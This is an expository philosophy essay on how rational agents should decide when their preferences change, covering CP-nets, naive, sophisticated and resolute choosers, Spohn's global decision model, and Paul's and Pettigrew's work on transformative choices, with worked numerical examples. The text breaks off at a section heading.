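Cadilhac and colleagues build on work by Boutilier and others and represent preferences by a network called a CP-net. It lists the agent's preferences about each feature of an outcome, such as the meal or the drink, and records which other features they depend on. The agent need not know every feature in advance. She draws provisional conclusions from what she has, and revises them when something new turns up. In their worked version, she discovers wine as well as turmeric:

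| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | Coffee over tea | Coffee over tea |
| Turmeric | Unknown | Turmeric over no turmeric |
| Meal | Fish over soup | With turmeric, soup over fish; without it, fish over soup |
| Wine | Unknown | With fish, white over red; with soup, red over white |

The preference for coffee doesn't depend on anything new, so it stays. The preferences about wine depend on the meal, but the meal doesn't depend on the wine, so they don't create a conflict. Only the preference about the meal now depends on whether the soup contains turmeric. The update keeps the old preference for the case without turmeric and adds the opposite one for the case with it. Bradley's rule has the same effect when "soup" becomes "soup without turmeric", but here the structure of the network determines the result.

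The table doesn't quite fit the story, however. In the story, she thinks turmeric goes badly with fish, but in the network she prefers turmeric whatever she eats. By the rules for CP-nets, her ranking is soup with turmeric, fish with turmeric, fish without, and soup without. To match the story, her preference about turmeric would have to depend on the meal, just as her preference about the meal depends on turmeric.

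If a new preference contradicts the old ones, Cadilhac and colleagues also look for the repair that changes the fewest preferences, and they break ties by giving up the more dependent preferences first. A feature's "surrender value" is 0 if it depends on no other feature, and otherwise one more than the highest value among the features it depends on. Turmeric and drink (coffee or tea) have a value of 0, the meal 1 and wine 2, so she would give up a preference about wine before one about the meal. This is reasonable for wine, but dependence is a poor guide to importance. She would also give up her preference about the meal before her preference for coffee over tea, even if she hardly cared which she drank.

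If the repairs are still tied, the model keeps only the preferences they share. The diner's preferences all concern a single feature, cuisine, so they have the same surrender value. One repair keeps Afghan over Bangladeshi and the other keeps Bangladeshi over Chinese, so the model drops both preferences. She is left preferring Chinese to Afghan, with no view of how Bangladeshi compares with either. Cadilhac and colleagues accept such gaps because they think people usually have incomplete preferences.

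A CP-net also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a menu doesn't say whether the soup contains turmeric, and the soup eater thinks the chances are even. If soup with turmeric has a desirability of 10, fish 6 and plain soup 4, the soup averages 7 and she should order it. If soup with turmeric has a desirability of only 7, the soup averages 5.5 and she should order the fish. The three dishes rank in the same order in both cases. Cadilhac and colleagues turn the network into utilities when beliefs matter, but they acknowledge that infinitely many utility functions fit the same network.

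## Choosing when a change of preference is foreseen

Nora has to decide whether to book a month abroad. If she goes, she will then have to choose between returning to her quiet evenings at home and giving up her flat to keep travelling. At the moment she would most like to go and then settle down again. Her second choice is not to go at all, and her last is to spend years travelling. But she expects that after a month away she will be restless and want to keep travelling.

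Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree. Each point where somebody must choose is a node, the options are branches, and every path ends in an outcome. If Nora's utilities stayed the same, she could find the best path now and follow it. In the 1950s, economists began to ask what she should do if she will rank the outcomes differently by the time she reaches the second node.

### Rewards that change places

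Robert Strotz, who began this work in 1955–56, studied how people discount the future. Most people would rather have a reward sooner than later, and they value it more as it gets closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments suggesting that this can reverse a person's ranking of two rewards.

Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. She can have either €50 on day 10 or €100 on day 13. On day 0, the smaller sum is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one 100/14, or about 7.1, so she plans to wait for the larger. On day 8, they are worth the same, about 16.7 each. By day 10, the smaller sum is worth 50 and the larger only 100/4 = 25, so she takes the smaller.

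This couldn't happen if each day's delay took the same percentage off a reward's value. At 10 per cent a day, the €100 would always be worth about 1.46 times as much as the €50, however far off they both were.

Between day 0 and day 10 her ranking of two particular outcomes has reversed, although she has learned nothing and still values rewards by the same formula. She could have predicted the reversal. Someone who discounts like this may plan for years to save for her retirement, yet spend the money each month on a small treat.

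### A potential addict

Peter Hammond (1976) treated the problem more generally, by letting an agent have any preferences at all at each node. His example is a potential addict, whose tree has the same shape as Nora's. A man is deciding whether to try a drug. He would most like to try it and then stop, and he would rather never try it than become addicted. Once he has tried it, though, he will prefer to carry on. With some invented utilities:

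| Outcome | Utility before trying | Utility after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Try it, then stop | 10 | 3 |
| Never try it | 6 | No longer possible |
| Become addicted | 0 | 8 |

His choice depends on how he plans. A naive chooser picks the path that looks best now and takes the first step along it. He tries the drug, intending to stop, then finds he would rather continue, and ends up with the outcome he originally ranked last.

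A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree. At the second node he will carry on, because he will then value carrying on at 8 and stopping at 3. Trying the drug would therefore lead to addiction, which he now values at 0, so he does better to abstain, which he values at 6. This method, called backward induction, needs a definite prediction of his choice at every later node. His later utilities wouldn't provide one if he were going to be indifferent between stopping and carrying on. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) proposed treating the successive selves as players in a game and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no self could do better by changing only its own choice.

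A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops because that was his plan, even though he would now rather keep taking it. He does best of all by his original utilities, with 10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works through the same tree with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them untied and then sail home, but he predicts that their song will make him want to stay on their island forever. A naive Ulysses sails untied and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, accepting some humiliation to get home. His choice is hard to fault at the moment he makes it, though some philosophers say that he still falls short of full rationality over time, because he couldn't trust himself to follow the better path.

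Few people can predict their later preferences as confidently as Ulysses. If the potential addict thinks he will still want to stop with probability p, trying the drug is worth 10p and abstaining is worth 6, so he should try it only if p is above 0.6. A man who puts p at 0.9 when it is really 0.3 expects 9 from trying the drug, but men like him get 3 on average. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, studied how much people's awareness of their lack of self-control affects whether they become addicted.

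Foresight also gives people a reason to remove their own options. If a friend could lock the drug away after the first dose, the potential addict could have his favourite outcome, and he should be willing to give up as much as 4 points for this. He could instead arrange a penalty for carrying on, which would work if it took more than 5 points from his later self. Ordinary people often do such things. Schelling (1980) mentions the Christmas savings accounts that banks offered to customers who were poor at saving.

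Addicts and potential addicts sometimes deliberately limit what they will be able to buy. Like the man who stays out of the bar, they would have no reason to do this if they expected their preferences to stay the same. The economist Yuengert makes this point against the theory of addiction that began with Stigler and Becker. He argues that the theory explains some of what addicts do, but not why they limit their own choices in this way.

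### One person or several

The three ways of planning assume different relations between a person's earlier and later selves. The naive chooser assumes that he will still have the same preferences at the second node. The sophisticated chooser treats his later self much like another person, whose behaviour he can predict and perhaps restrict, but whose decisions he can't make. The resolute chooser makes his later self's decision in advance. Spohn points out that this makes sense only if the two selves are one person, because in game theory no player can commit another.

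Even within one person, it is not obvious how an earlier decision could have this authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against everything one now prefers seems to defy the notion of preference. If the man cares about keeping to his plans, his utilities should include that. Suppose keeping to the plan were worth 6 points to him. After he had tried the drug, stopping would be worth 3 + 6 = 9, which is more than 8. He would stop because he preferred to, and a sophisticated chooser could have foreseen that.

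The encyclopedia also states that resolute choice doesn't apply to Ulysses, because his attitudes change. Edward McClennen, who developed the idea in a 1990 book, is best known for using it to defend agents whose preferences stay the same but violate an axiom of expected utility. But Spohn thinks resolute choice can be reasonable for a person whose preferences will change.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that being rational means following whatever way of deliberating best serves one's concerns, even when it recommends an action that doesn't serve them. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. Any payment would come before it is time to drink, so by then you would have no reason to drink the toxin. If you know that,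 you can hardly form the intention tonight. McClennen and Gauthier say that a rational person who was right to plan to drink the toxin would then drink it. Many people find that absurd, though they admire someone who sticks to a plan to stop smoking.

Michael Bratman's account may explain the difference. He suggests that a person with a plan should consider how she will see things when the plan is over, and should usually avoid departing from it in ways she will regret. If the addict's craving would fade a month after he stopped, he would later be glad he had kept to his plan. If his tastes had changed for good, he might never regret carrying on, and Bratman's condition would give him much less reason to stop. A person who does not drink the toxin has nothing to regret either, since the money is already in the bank.

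The first kind of addict faces what Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, calls temptation, a temporary shift in preference after which the old preference returns. In her example, someone plans to stream one episode of a television series during her coffee break, but after watching it she wants another. Thoma argues that the usual argument for resolve fails if we judge choices by how well they satisfy the agent's preferences among outcomes. If we instead judge them by her more basic desires, which her preferences can misrepresent, the viewer may well be right to go back to work, because this serves those desires. Except in a special case, she needs no separate rule about sticking to plans.

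Thoma's proposal seems right about the coffee break, but it doesn't help when the basic desires themselves change. It also gives Nora no way to tell whether a new love of travel would misrepresent what she wants or express it better than her present preferences do. Her decision tree has the same shape as the addict's, yet many people would advise him to avoid the drug and her to go and see how she feels.

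### A tree of selves

Spohn thinks that the trees themselves are at fault. He describes them in a general form, the global decision model, which has three kinds of node:

- **Agent nodes**, where somebody chooses. Each has its own local decision model, made up of the person at that time, the options, the person's degrees of belief and the person's utilities.
- **Chance nodes**, where something other than a choice determines what happens next.
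- **End nodes**, the outcomes, to which the person at each agent node assigns utilities.

The tree starts from an agent node, and an option at one agent node may lead to another agent node with quite different beliefs or utilities. The tree can therefore represent changes of taste as well as the effects of new information. In Spohn's terms, each agent node is a different agent, and all the agents in a tree are possible stages of one person. Game theorists had already split a single player into separate agents in this way.

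According to Spohn, economists since Strotz have assumed that such a tree contains everything a rational person needs to choose. If so, two situations with the same tree must have the same solution. He tries to refute this with two pairs of stories. The stories in each pair are meant to have the same tree, but the sensible choice differs. His case relies on our intuitions about what is sensible, but he argues that no theory of rationality can do without them.

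### A medical test and a forgotten train

In the first story, a patient has an even chance of having a serious disease. The treatment works well for people who have it, but has quite unpleasant side effects for people who don't. In the second, a traveller knows that tomorrow's train leaves at either 8 or 11 in the morning, with equal probability, and can't find out which. He can go to the station early and perhaps wait three hours, or go late and perhaps miss the train. Spohn gives both men the same utilities:

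| | Disease, or train at 8 | No disease, or train at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

Without further information, treatment has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and refusing it has 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. The patient should have the treatment, and the traveller should go early.

The doctor then offers a test that costs almost nothing. Half the time it gives no result, and the patient will have the treatment anyway, with an expected value of 0. A quarter of the time it shows that he has the disease, and he will have the treatment, with a value of 2. In the remaining quarter it shows that he doesn't have the disease, and he can refuse the treatment, also with a value of 2. Taking the test therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, against 0 without it, so he should take it.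 This illustrates a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates degrees of belief by conditionalisation (the standard rule for learning something for certain) never expects to lose by looking at free evidence.

The traveller can write down the two departure times tonight or rely on his memory. If he doesn't write them down, there is a 50 per cent chance that he will still remember both in the morning. Otherwise he will have forgotten one of them, with an equal chance for each, and will be certain that the train leaves at the time he remembers. He may therefore become certain of either time or remain uncertain, with the same probabilities as in the patient's case. Spohn says that the patient should obviously take the test, but that the traveller should obviously write down the times.

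But the figures in Spohn's model don't fit this advice. He gives a probability of zero to waking up certain of 8 o'clock when the train leaves at 11, and likewise to waking up certain of 11 when it leaves at 8. So the true departure time is never the one the traveller forgets. A memory like that is as good as a timetable, and he ought to rely on it. Ordinary forgetting has nothing to do with when the train leaves, and it gives different probabilities:

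| Certain in the morning of | Train leaves at | Spohn's probability | Ordinary forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Neither | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Expected utility of not writing** | | **1** | **−1** |

If the agent writes down the times, he stays uncertain and goes early, which has an expected value of 0. By Spohn's figures, writing them down loses him a point compared with relying on memory, but with ordinary forgetting it gains him one. If r is the probability that the time he remembers is the right one when he has forgotten the other, relying on memory has an expected value of 4r − 3, so he should rely on it only if r is above three quarters.

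Spohn knew that the probabilities had to match. He granted that forgetting doesn't usually behave like learning, but said it does in his story. If so, the advice to write down the times is wrong; otherwise the advice is right, but the trees differ because tonight's self gives different probabilities to the final chance nodes.

The mismatch is easy to miss because in both versions the traveller's average degree of belief tomorrow that the train leaves at 8 will be 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as tonight. To tell learning from forgetting, he needs his present probability that the train leaves at 8, given that he wakes up certain that it does. This is 100 per cent on Spohn's figures and 50 per cent with ordinary forgetting. The tree can include that probability, so this pair of stories doesn't show that anything is missing from it.

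### A brochure and a street market

Spohn's other two stories are about changes of taste, and here the trees do match. In one, a man reads a beautiful holiday brochure late in the evening. One trip looks well worth its €3,000 price, but he can't book until morning. He can commit himself now to going straight to the travel agency, allowing no further doubts, or he can sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go.

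In the other, he is about to walk down a street abroad where hawkers sell cheap, ornate goods. He thinks the goods are not worth the €20 the hawkers ask, or even the €5 they might settle for. He can ignore the hawkers, or he can listen and risk being persuaded that the goods are worth buying.

At the start he gives his preferred option a utility of 1 and the other 0. He prefers booking in the first story and not buying in the second. If he commits himself or closes his mind, he keeps that preference and acts on it. If he sleeps on it or listens, there is an even chance that his utilities will be reversed.

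By his present utilities, fixing the decision is worth 1 in both stories, and leaving it open is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A sophisticated chooser would therefore commit himself to the holiday now, just as he would ignore the hawkers. If he instead scored each path by the utilities he would have at the end of it, both options would be worth 1 in both stories, since he would always get what he then wanted. Many people would sleep on the holiday decision but ignore the hawkers, and neither calculation supports that pair of choices. Spohn doesn't think either story has an objectively right answer. He says only that this pair of choices is reasonable, and that no rule based on the tree alone gives both.

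*Dynamic choice*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simpler example with the same moral. One restaurant serves pizza, pasta and salad, and another serves only salad. A diner who doesn't know what she will feel like eating has a reason to choose the first, but one who expects the pizza to tempt her has a reason to choose the second. Both diners expect that their preferences may change, but only the second wants to stop herself from acting on the change.

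Spohn concludes that the tree leaves out whether a later self is in a superior or inferior position to decide. People are better placed to decide after learning something and worse placed after forgetting something. They are usually better placed in a sober state than in emotional turmoil or when about to yield to a seducer. The man mistrusts his excitement about the brochure and expects to judge better in the morning, but worse with a hawker beside him.

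Spohn doesn't think these rankings have to be the same for everybody. Someone who has learned to trust his rare excitements and regard his usual soberness as merely dull could reasonably commit himself to the holiday tonight. Likewise, if Nora thinks a month abroad would show her what she has been missing, she can leave the later choice until she comes home. But if she expects to come home infatuated with travel, she might sign a new lease on her flat before she leaves.

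Spohn admits that he hasn't worked out how to add this judgement to the model or what rule should then apply. The judgement may also merely repeat what the agent already wants. A man who is set on the holiday can always declare that his excited self is the better judge. To guard against this, he should compare the conditions under which each self decides, ignoring what each would choose. He might ask whether he would trust a late-night decision not to book any more than he trusts his late-night decision to book.

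### Describing the choice more finely

An obvious reply to Spohn is that his two trees look the same only because he has drawn them too coarsely. Suppose that whether the holiday is worth its price doesn't depend on the man's mood. It might be worth it, for example, if he would look back on it with pleasure for years. A worthwhile purchase has a utility of 1, a waste of money −1 and buying nothing 0. He thinks it 60 per cent likely that the holiday is worthwhile, so committing himself has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

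Now suppose that he would still want to go in the morning with probability 0.7 if the holiday is worthwhile, but only 0.2 if it isn't. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, as Spohn's tree requires. But sleeping on it is now worth 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34, so he should wait.

For the hawkers, suppose he thinks it 40 per cent likely that their goods are worth buying, and that they would talk him round half the time whether they are or not. Listening is then worth 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1, and he should walk on. He should listen, however, to a more honest dealer, who would persuade him with probability 0.8 if the goods were worth buying and 0.3 if they weren't:

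| | Chance that he buys if it is worthwhile | Chance that he buys if it isn't | Keep an open mind | Decide now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.34** | 0.20 |
| Hawkers | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 | **0** |
| Honest dealer | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.14** | 0 |

In all three rows, he has an even chance of buying. The rows differ in how closely his later preference would follow the facts. The medical test differed from ordinary forgetting in the same way.

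Spohn concedes that somebody could plausibly redraw his trees to show a difference. He replies that one could then find subtler stories in which the problem returns, and that it would be hard to settle whether finer trees could handle every new counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry about expected utility in general, that the theory gives no guidance if outcomes can be redescribed without limit.

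The finer tree does better than that as long as the man can say what would make the purchase worthwhile without mentioning what he will come to want. He can then make a prediction and check it, perhaps by counting how many of his past souvenirs he still likes. But the tree treats a change of taste as evidence about a fact, which Spohn meant to exclude. In his stories, only how attractive the holiday or the goods seem changes. If the man will enjoy the holiday if and only if he still wants it, and whether it was worthwhile depends on nothing else, then his waking preference isn't evidence of anything and the finer tree doesn't help him.

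### Wanting to be reasonable

Cadilhac and colleagues answer Spohn differently. They say that the man in both stories wants to be a certain kind of agent, one who doesn't act on impulse. On their reading, a global decision model can't represent this wish, because it attaches utilities to the end nodes and not to the agents along the way. They use their networks of dependent preferences instead. The man prefers being reasonable to being unreasonable, and his preferences about how to decide depend on that:

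| | Holiday | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of agent | Reasonable over unreasonable | Reasonable over unreasonable |
| Purchase | Buying over not buying | Not buying over buying |
| If he prefers to be reasonable and has that preference about buying | Waiting over not waiting | Not listening over listening |

If the man no longer wants the holiday in the morning, he revises the second row by their rule of least change.

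The result agrees with Spohn's intuitions, although Cadilhac and colleagues swap the labels at one point. Like Spohn, they use a₁ for deciding at once or ignoring the hawkers, and a₂ for waiting or listening. They first say, correctly, that a₂ seems best for the holiday and a₁ for the market. On the next page they say that avoiding impulse favours a₁ for the holiday and a₂ for the market, which would have the man commit to the trip at once and listen to the hawkers. Their final networks are correct, so this is only a slip.

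A more serious problem is that they assume the answer instead of deriving it. Being reasonable doesn't imply that one should wait in the first story but refuse to listen in the second. Both waiting and listening delay the decision and expose the man to further influences, and somebody could think it reasonable to hear what a seller has to say. The bottom row of the table records the judgement that a night's sleep improves his decisions and a hawker's sales talk makes them worse. This judgement is the same as Spohn's missing information.

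The tree can still represent that judgement, because each end node lies at the end of exactly one path, so its utility can depend on how the man got there. If he attaches 0.6 points to having slept on a large purchase, whatever he then decides, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 by his present utilities, against 1 for committing himself. If he attaches no such bonus to listening to hawkers, he still ignores them. The tree also includes probabilities, which the networks leave out. If there were one chance in a thousand that the hawkers would change his mind, and he enjoyed their company, he might as well stop and chat, but the network would still rule out listening.

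The bonus can't be the same for everybody, though. Suppose someone always talks himself out of pleasures overnight and is sorry a week later. His tree might have the same shape and probabilities, but he makes his mistakes by sleeping on decisions. He should attach his bonus to acting on the spot, and he can know that only from his own history.

### Telling advice from manipulation

Someone who tries to change Nora's mind may be advising or manipulating her, and the two can look the same in a decision tree that shows only her preferences before and after. A friend who persuades her to take a trip and a salesman who talks her into one may cause the same reversal with the same probability. If she considers only the reversal, she has as much reason to avoid her friend as to avoid the salesman.

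A useful test is whether the person would have changed her mind just as readily if the trip had been a bad idea. With the ticket seller she would have, but not with an honest friend. But the speaker's honesty isn't enough. If Nora always gives way to a warm voice, even a friend who recommends only good trips may leave her no better at telling good trips from bad, because a worse suggestion from someone equally charming would have convinced her just as easily. In that case she can rely on her friend's judgement, but not on her own feeling of being persuaded.

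True statements don't guarantee that the hearer will be in a better position to decide. A hawker can describe his goods accurately while hurrying the buyer, flattering him and keeping him from looking at the next stall. These methods work about equally well for good and bad purchases, so they leave the buyer in a worse position to decide even if he has more facts than before. But someone who raises his voice to warn of a real danger may leave the hearer in a better position, although he has frightened her.

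The best time to judge an influence is usually before it starts, since a successful manipulator may also persuade his victim that she now sees things clearly. But people can misjudge an influence beforehand too. Someone who is sure that all unfamiliar music is noise will see every invitation to a concert as an attempt to corrupt her taste. An agent could compromise by listening now and deciding later, away from the speaker. Spohn's traveller could do this by leaving his wallet at the hotel when he goes to the market. He would lose little by waiting if the advice was good, since a good reason to buy a rug will usually still be a good reason tomorrow.

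Waiting works less well when the influence has permanently changed a fundamental preference. If a month of concerts with a friend has given Nora a lasting love of jazz, she will still love it after a night's sleep. The same would be true if a record company had produced that love by clever advertising. There may also be no fact about the worth of jazz that would make her new taste correct or mistaken. She can still ask whether she would mind learning how she acquired it, but her answer may depend on whether she judges by her old preferences or her new ones.

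## Which of an agent's preferences should count

It matters little whether Nora judges her love of jazz by her old preferences or her new ones, but the same question matters far more when someone is deciding whether to become a parent. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers a life of close friends and volunteering at an evening club for disabled adults, but he expects that if he adopted, he would come to love the child so much that he would rather spend his time at home. He shouldn't adopt according to his present preferences, but he should according to the ones he would acquire.

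### What nobody can know beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people in this position can't even work out what their later preferences would be. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if you have to go through it to learn what it is like, as with tasting a durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. Her argument goes roughly like this:

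1. To choose by expected utility, you need a utility for having a child and another for not having one.
2. In a personal choice like this, the utility depends mainly on what living with the outcome would be like for you.
3. You normally judge that by imagining yourself in the situation.
4. You can't accurately imagine being a parent until you are one, and by then you may care about different things.
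5. So you have no utility for having a child, and can't make the choice rationally in this way.

Paul doesn't think that asking parents solves the problem. She argues that statistics about other people are too coarse to predict how you would find parenthood, and that a choice based on them would not be authentic, because an authentic choice draws on your own real or imagined acquaintance with what you are choosing. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what parenthood is like, whatever it turns out to be. Critics reply that you can answer that question without imagining parenthood, so by her own standard this choice isn't authentic either.

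Some philosophers reject the second step. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson say that only a "texture fetishist" would let the feel of an experience largely determine its value. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli show how someone could decide without knowing what an experience would feel like. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35, and what parenthood would be like 0.25. Her partner wants a child, and money favors neither option, so each gets half of its weight. Having a child then scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before she considers what parenthood would be like. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, even if parenthood would be dreadful. Paul and two colleagues answer that people may give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

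Others reject the fourth step, or deny that it matters. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa point out that you can know how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like, much as people who have never broken a leg know they wouldn't enjoy it. Pettigrew treats the unknown utility as one more thing to be uncertain about. If 40 per cent of parents who were once like you give having children a utility of 2, and the other 60 per cent give it 4, your expected utility from having children is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Sarah Moss objects that beliefs based on sparse statistics aren't knowledge, and so aren't fit to guide a decision. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, agrees that they aren't knowledge, but thinks more careful estimates can be justified without being knowledge.

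Paul seems right that imagination is a poor guide to parenthood, but she seems less right that nothing else can guide us. But the figure of 3.2 comes from people whose preferences have already changed. Someone who now gives parenthood a utility of 1 could accept that she would later give it 3.2 and still not know which number to use.

### Adding up the selves

Yoaav Isaacs says that an agent deciding whether to become a parent should use her present utilities, because a rational agent maximises expected utility by her present beliefs and utilities. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests asking which set of preferences she would prefer to have, though her answer may change once she is a parent. She could also go entirely by her later preferences, but then she would have to give up any value she now holds if she could replace it with one that was easier to satisfy.

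Pettigrew's proposal is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group. It scores an act a by the formula

V(a) = Σ pₐ(s) [α₁u₁(s) + α₂u₂(s) + … + αₙuₙ(s)]

Here s is a world, described fully enough to include how the agent's own utilities develop, and Σ sums over all such worlds. The expression pₐ(s) is her present degree of belief in s, supposing she does a. Each uᵢ(s) is the utility that her self at time i gives to s, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from world to world. The formula uses only her present beliefs because a rational agent's present beliefs already reflect what she used to know and what she may learn. Her present utilities don't reflect her utilities at other times in this way.

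Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job as a conservation officer. She has always valued conformity slightly more than deciding things for herself, but not enough to enjoy police work, which would leave her very little to decide. Conservation work would leave her somewhat more to decide, so it suits her better. But she has read that police recruits tend to grow more conformist, and expects she would come to like the work. The first three columns give Pettigrew's figures for how each self would rate the job Aneri ends up in. The last column uses invented weights of 0.1 for her past self, 0.7 for her present self and 0.2 for her future self.

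| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Favouring the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 | **5.3** | 4.4 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

With equal weights, police work scores (3 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 5.3, and she should join the police. If she favours the present, it scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, and she should choose conservation. Police work becomes the better choice when the future self's weight passes 2/7, about 29 per cent. A sophisticated chooser would only predict what the future officer will do, whereas Aneri also counts that officer's preferences.

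These figures assume that police work is certain to change her. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it will, and she would otherwise still rate it at 3, police work scores 0.5 × 5.3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.2 even with equal weights. Joining the police would make sense only if she were at least 86 per cent sure of the change.

The 10 is also higher than the story supports. Pettigrew describes police work as suiting the changed Aneri "very slightly better" than conservation suits her now, which suggests a figure more like 5.1. With that figure, she should join the police only if her future self had more than 95 per cent of the weight.

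### How finely to describe the outcomes

Averaging can give different answers depending on how one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would give a biography of the president 3 and a political drama −5, and she is 75 per cent sure that it's a biography. Noni's ratings are the other way round, and she is 75 per cent sure that it's a drama. Each of them gives seeing the film 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and staying at home 0. If they average these ratings, the film gets 1, so they should go. But if they average their ratings of each kind of film, both kinds get (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so they should stay at home.

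Pettigrew thinks the same thing happens with the selves of one person, because a later self's rating of "being a parent" already includes that self's beliefs about the child. His solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves cares about, and only then average their ratings.

The solution is sensible, but his example of the problem doesn't work. It concerns adopting a girl called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting scores 1. Adopting Sophie scores 2 when he leaves her character out of the description and 0 when he includes it. He gets the 0 by giving even odds that Sophie is an introvert in cases where, by his own account, he will have become certain that she is an extrovert. With probabilities that fit the rest of the story, adopting scores 2 both ways. Spohn's example of the forgetful traveller had a similar flaw. The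 problem could still arise if a parent's tastes came to match something about the child that the parent's beliefs had missed.

### Can one self's utilities be compared with another's?

We can add up the selves' utilities only if they are on a common scale. Nora faced a similar difficulty when she averaged the utilities her friend might have, but for her only the sizes of the gaps between utilities mattered. Aneri also needs a common zero, because the future police officer exists only if she joins the police, so adding a constant to the officer's utilities changes the score of only one of her two options. If we subtract 5, the officer's 10 becomes a 5, and with equal weights police work scores 3.7, which is less than conservation.

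One could set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but this scale has the same fault as it did for Nora's friend, where adding a month in hospital changed the result. In Pettigrew's example, Michael would raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures.

Another idea is to look for something that Aneri will value equally before and after the change, such as eating chocolate ice cream, but the utility she gives to "I eat chocolate ice cream" depends on the life she expects to be leading while she eats it. That utility rises too once she is a contented police officer. John Harsanyi's method, which he devised for comparing different people, would have her imagine being each of her selves and rank their situations. If Paul is right, she can't imagine being the self she most needs to understand.

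Pettigrew's own answer relies on comparing differences. Suppose that before Aneri joined the police, she rated wildlife photography, her dream job, at 12 and conservation at 5. If she later judges that her liking for police work has grown by as much as she used to prefer photography to conservation, it has risen by 7, from 3 to 10. A second judgement of this kind about another outcome fixes both the zero and the unit.

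This seems reasonable to ask of someone who has been through the change and remembers what she wanted before. But Aneri has to decide before she goes through it. She could ask officers who once felt as she does now, but people often remember poorly how much they used to want something, so her 10 will be a rough estimate at best.

### Who sets the weights?

The person deciding sets the weights for her different selves, and Pettigrew finds few weights that would make her irrational. He instead offers considerations for choosing them. Most come from Derek Parfit's view that how closely two selves are connected by memories, beliefs and values often matters more than whether they belong to the same person. Aneri may therefore reasonably give less weight to selves who are distant from her in time or who want very different things.

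Whether past selves should have any weight is more controversial. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and then, two weeks ago, lost interest and took up particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise her instruments and study hard, and without that work she wouldn't have been offered the university place. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman who goes to university partly because her late grandmother, who made sacrifices for her education, would have wanted it, which few people would call a bad reason.

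Pettigrew also thinks that Blandine may be obliged to give those selves some weight. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short summary of the view, mentions "something akin to a moral duty" to one's other selves. Robert Nozick argued against obligations of this kind, saying that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Blandine's younger selves weren't acting on her instructions either. The comparison with the grandmother shows that it is reasonable for her to consider what they wanted, but not that she would wrong them by ignoring it.

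Isaacs could object that the weights count the future twice. If Aneri already cares how happy she will be as an officer, her present rating of 3 may include that happiness, and giving her future officer self a separate weight adds it again. Pettigrew distinguishes the utilities that record what a self values from the combined utilities it should use for decisions. To keep to that distinction, Aneri has to leave her concern for her later satisfaction out of the 3, which may be hard to do.

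She can also cheat by choosing the weights to get the answer she already wants. If that answer is conservation, she only has to decide that the future officer deserves a weight below 29 per cent. One safeguard is to choose the weights before looking at the utilities. Another is to ask whether she would give the same weight to a future self who had changed just as much in a direction she approved of.

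Weights that always favour the present self also cause trouble over time, because a different self is present each year. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign an agreement now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects that once retired he will want his children to have the money. He might pay a fee to sign and later, if the scheme let him, another to cancel, which would leave him like the stamp collector, back where he started with less money. Giving all his selves equal weight at all times would prevent this, but Pettigrew argues against requiring it because people might then feel alienated from their decisions. He also denies that being open to such a loss makes someone irrational.

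### Preferences that come from pressure

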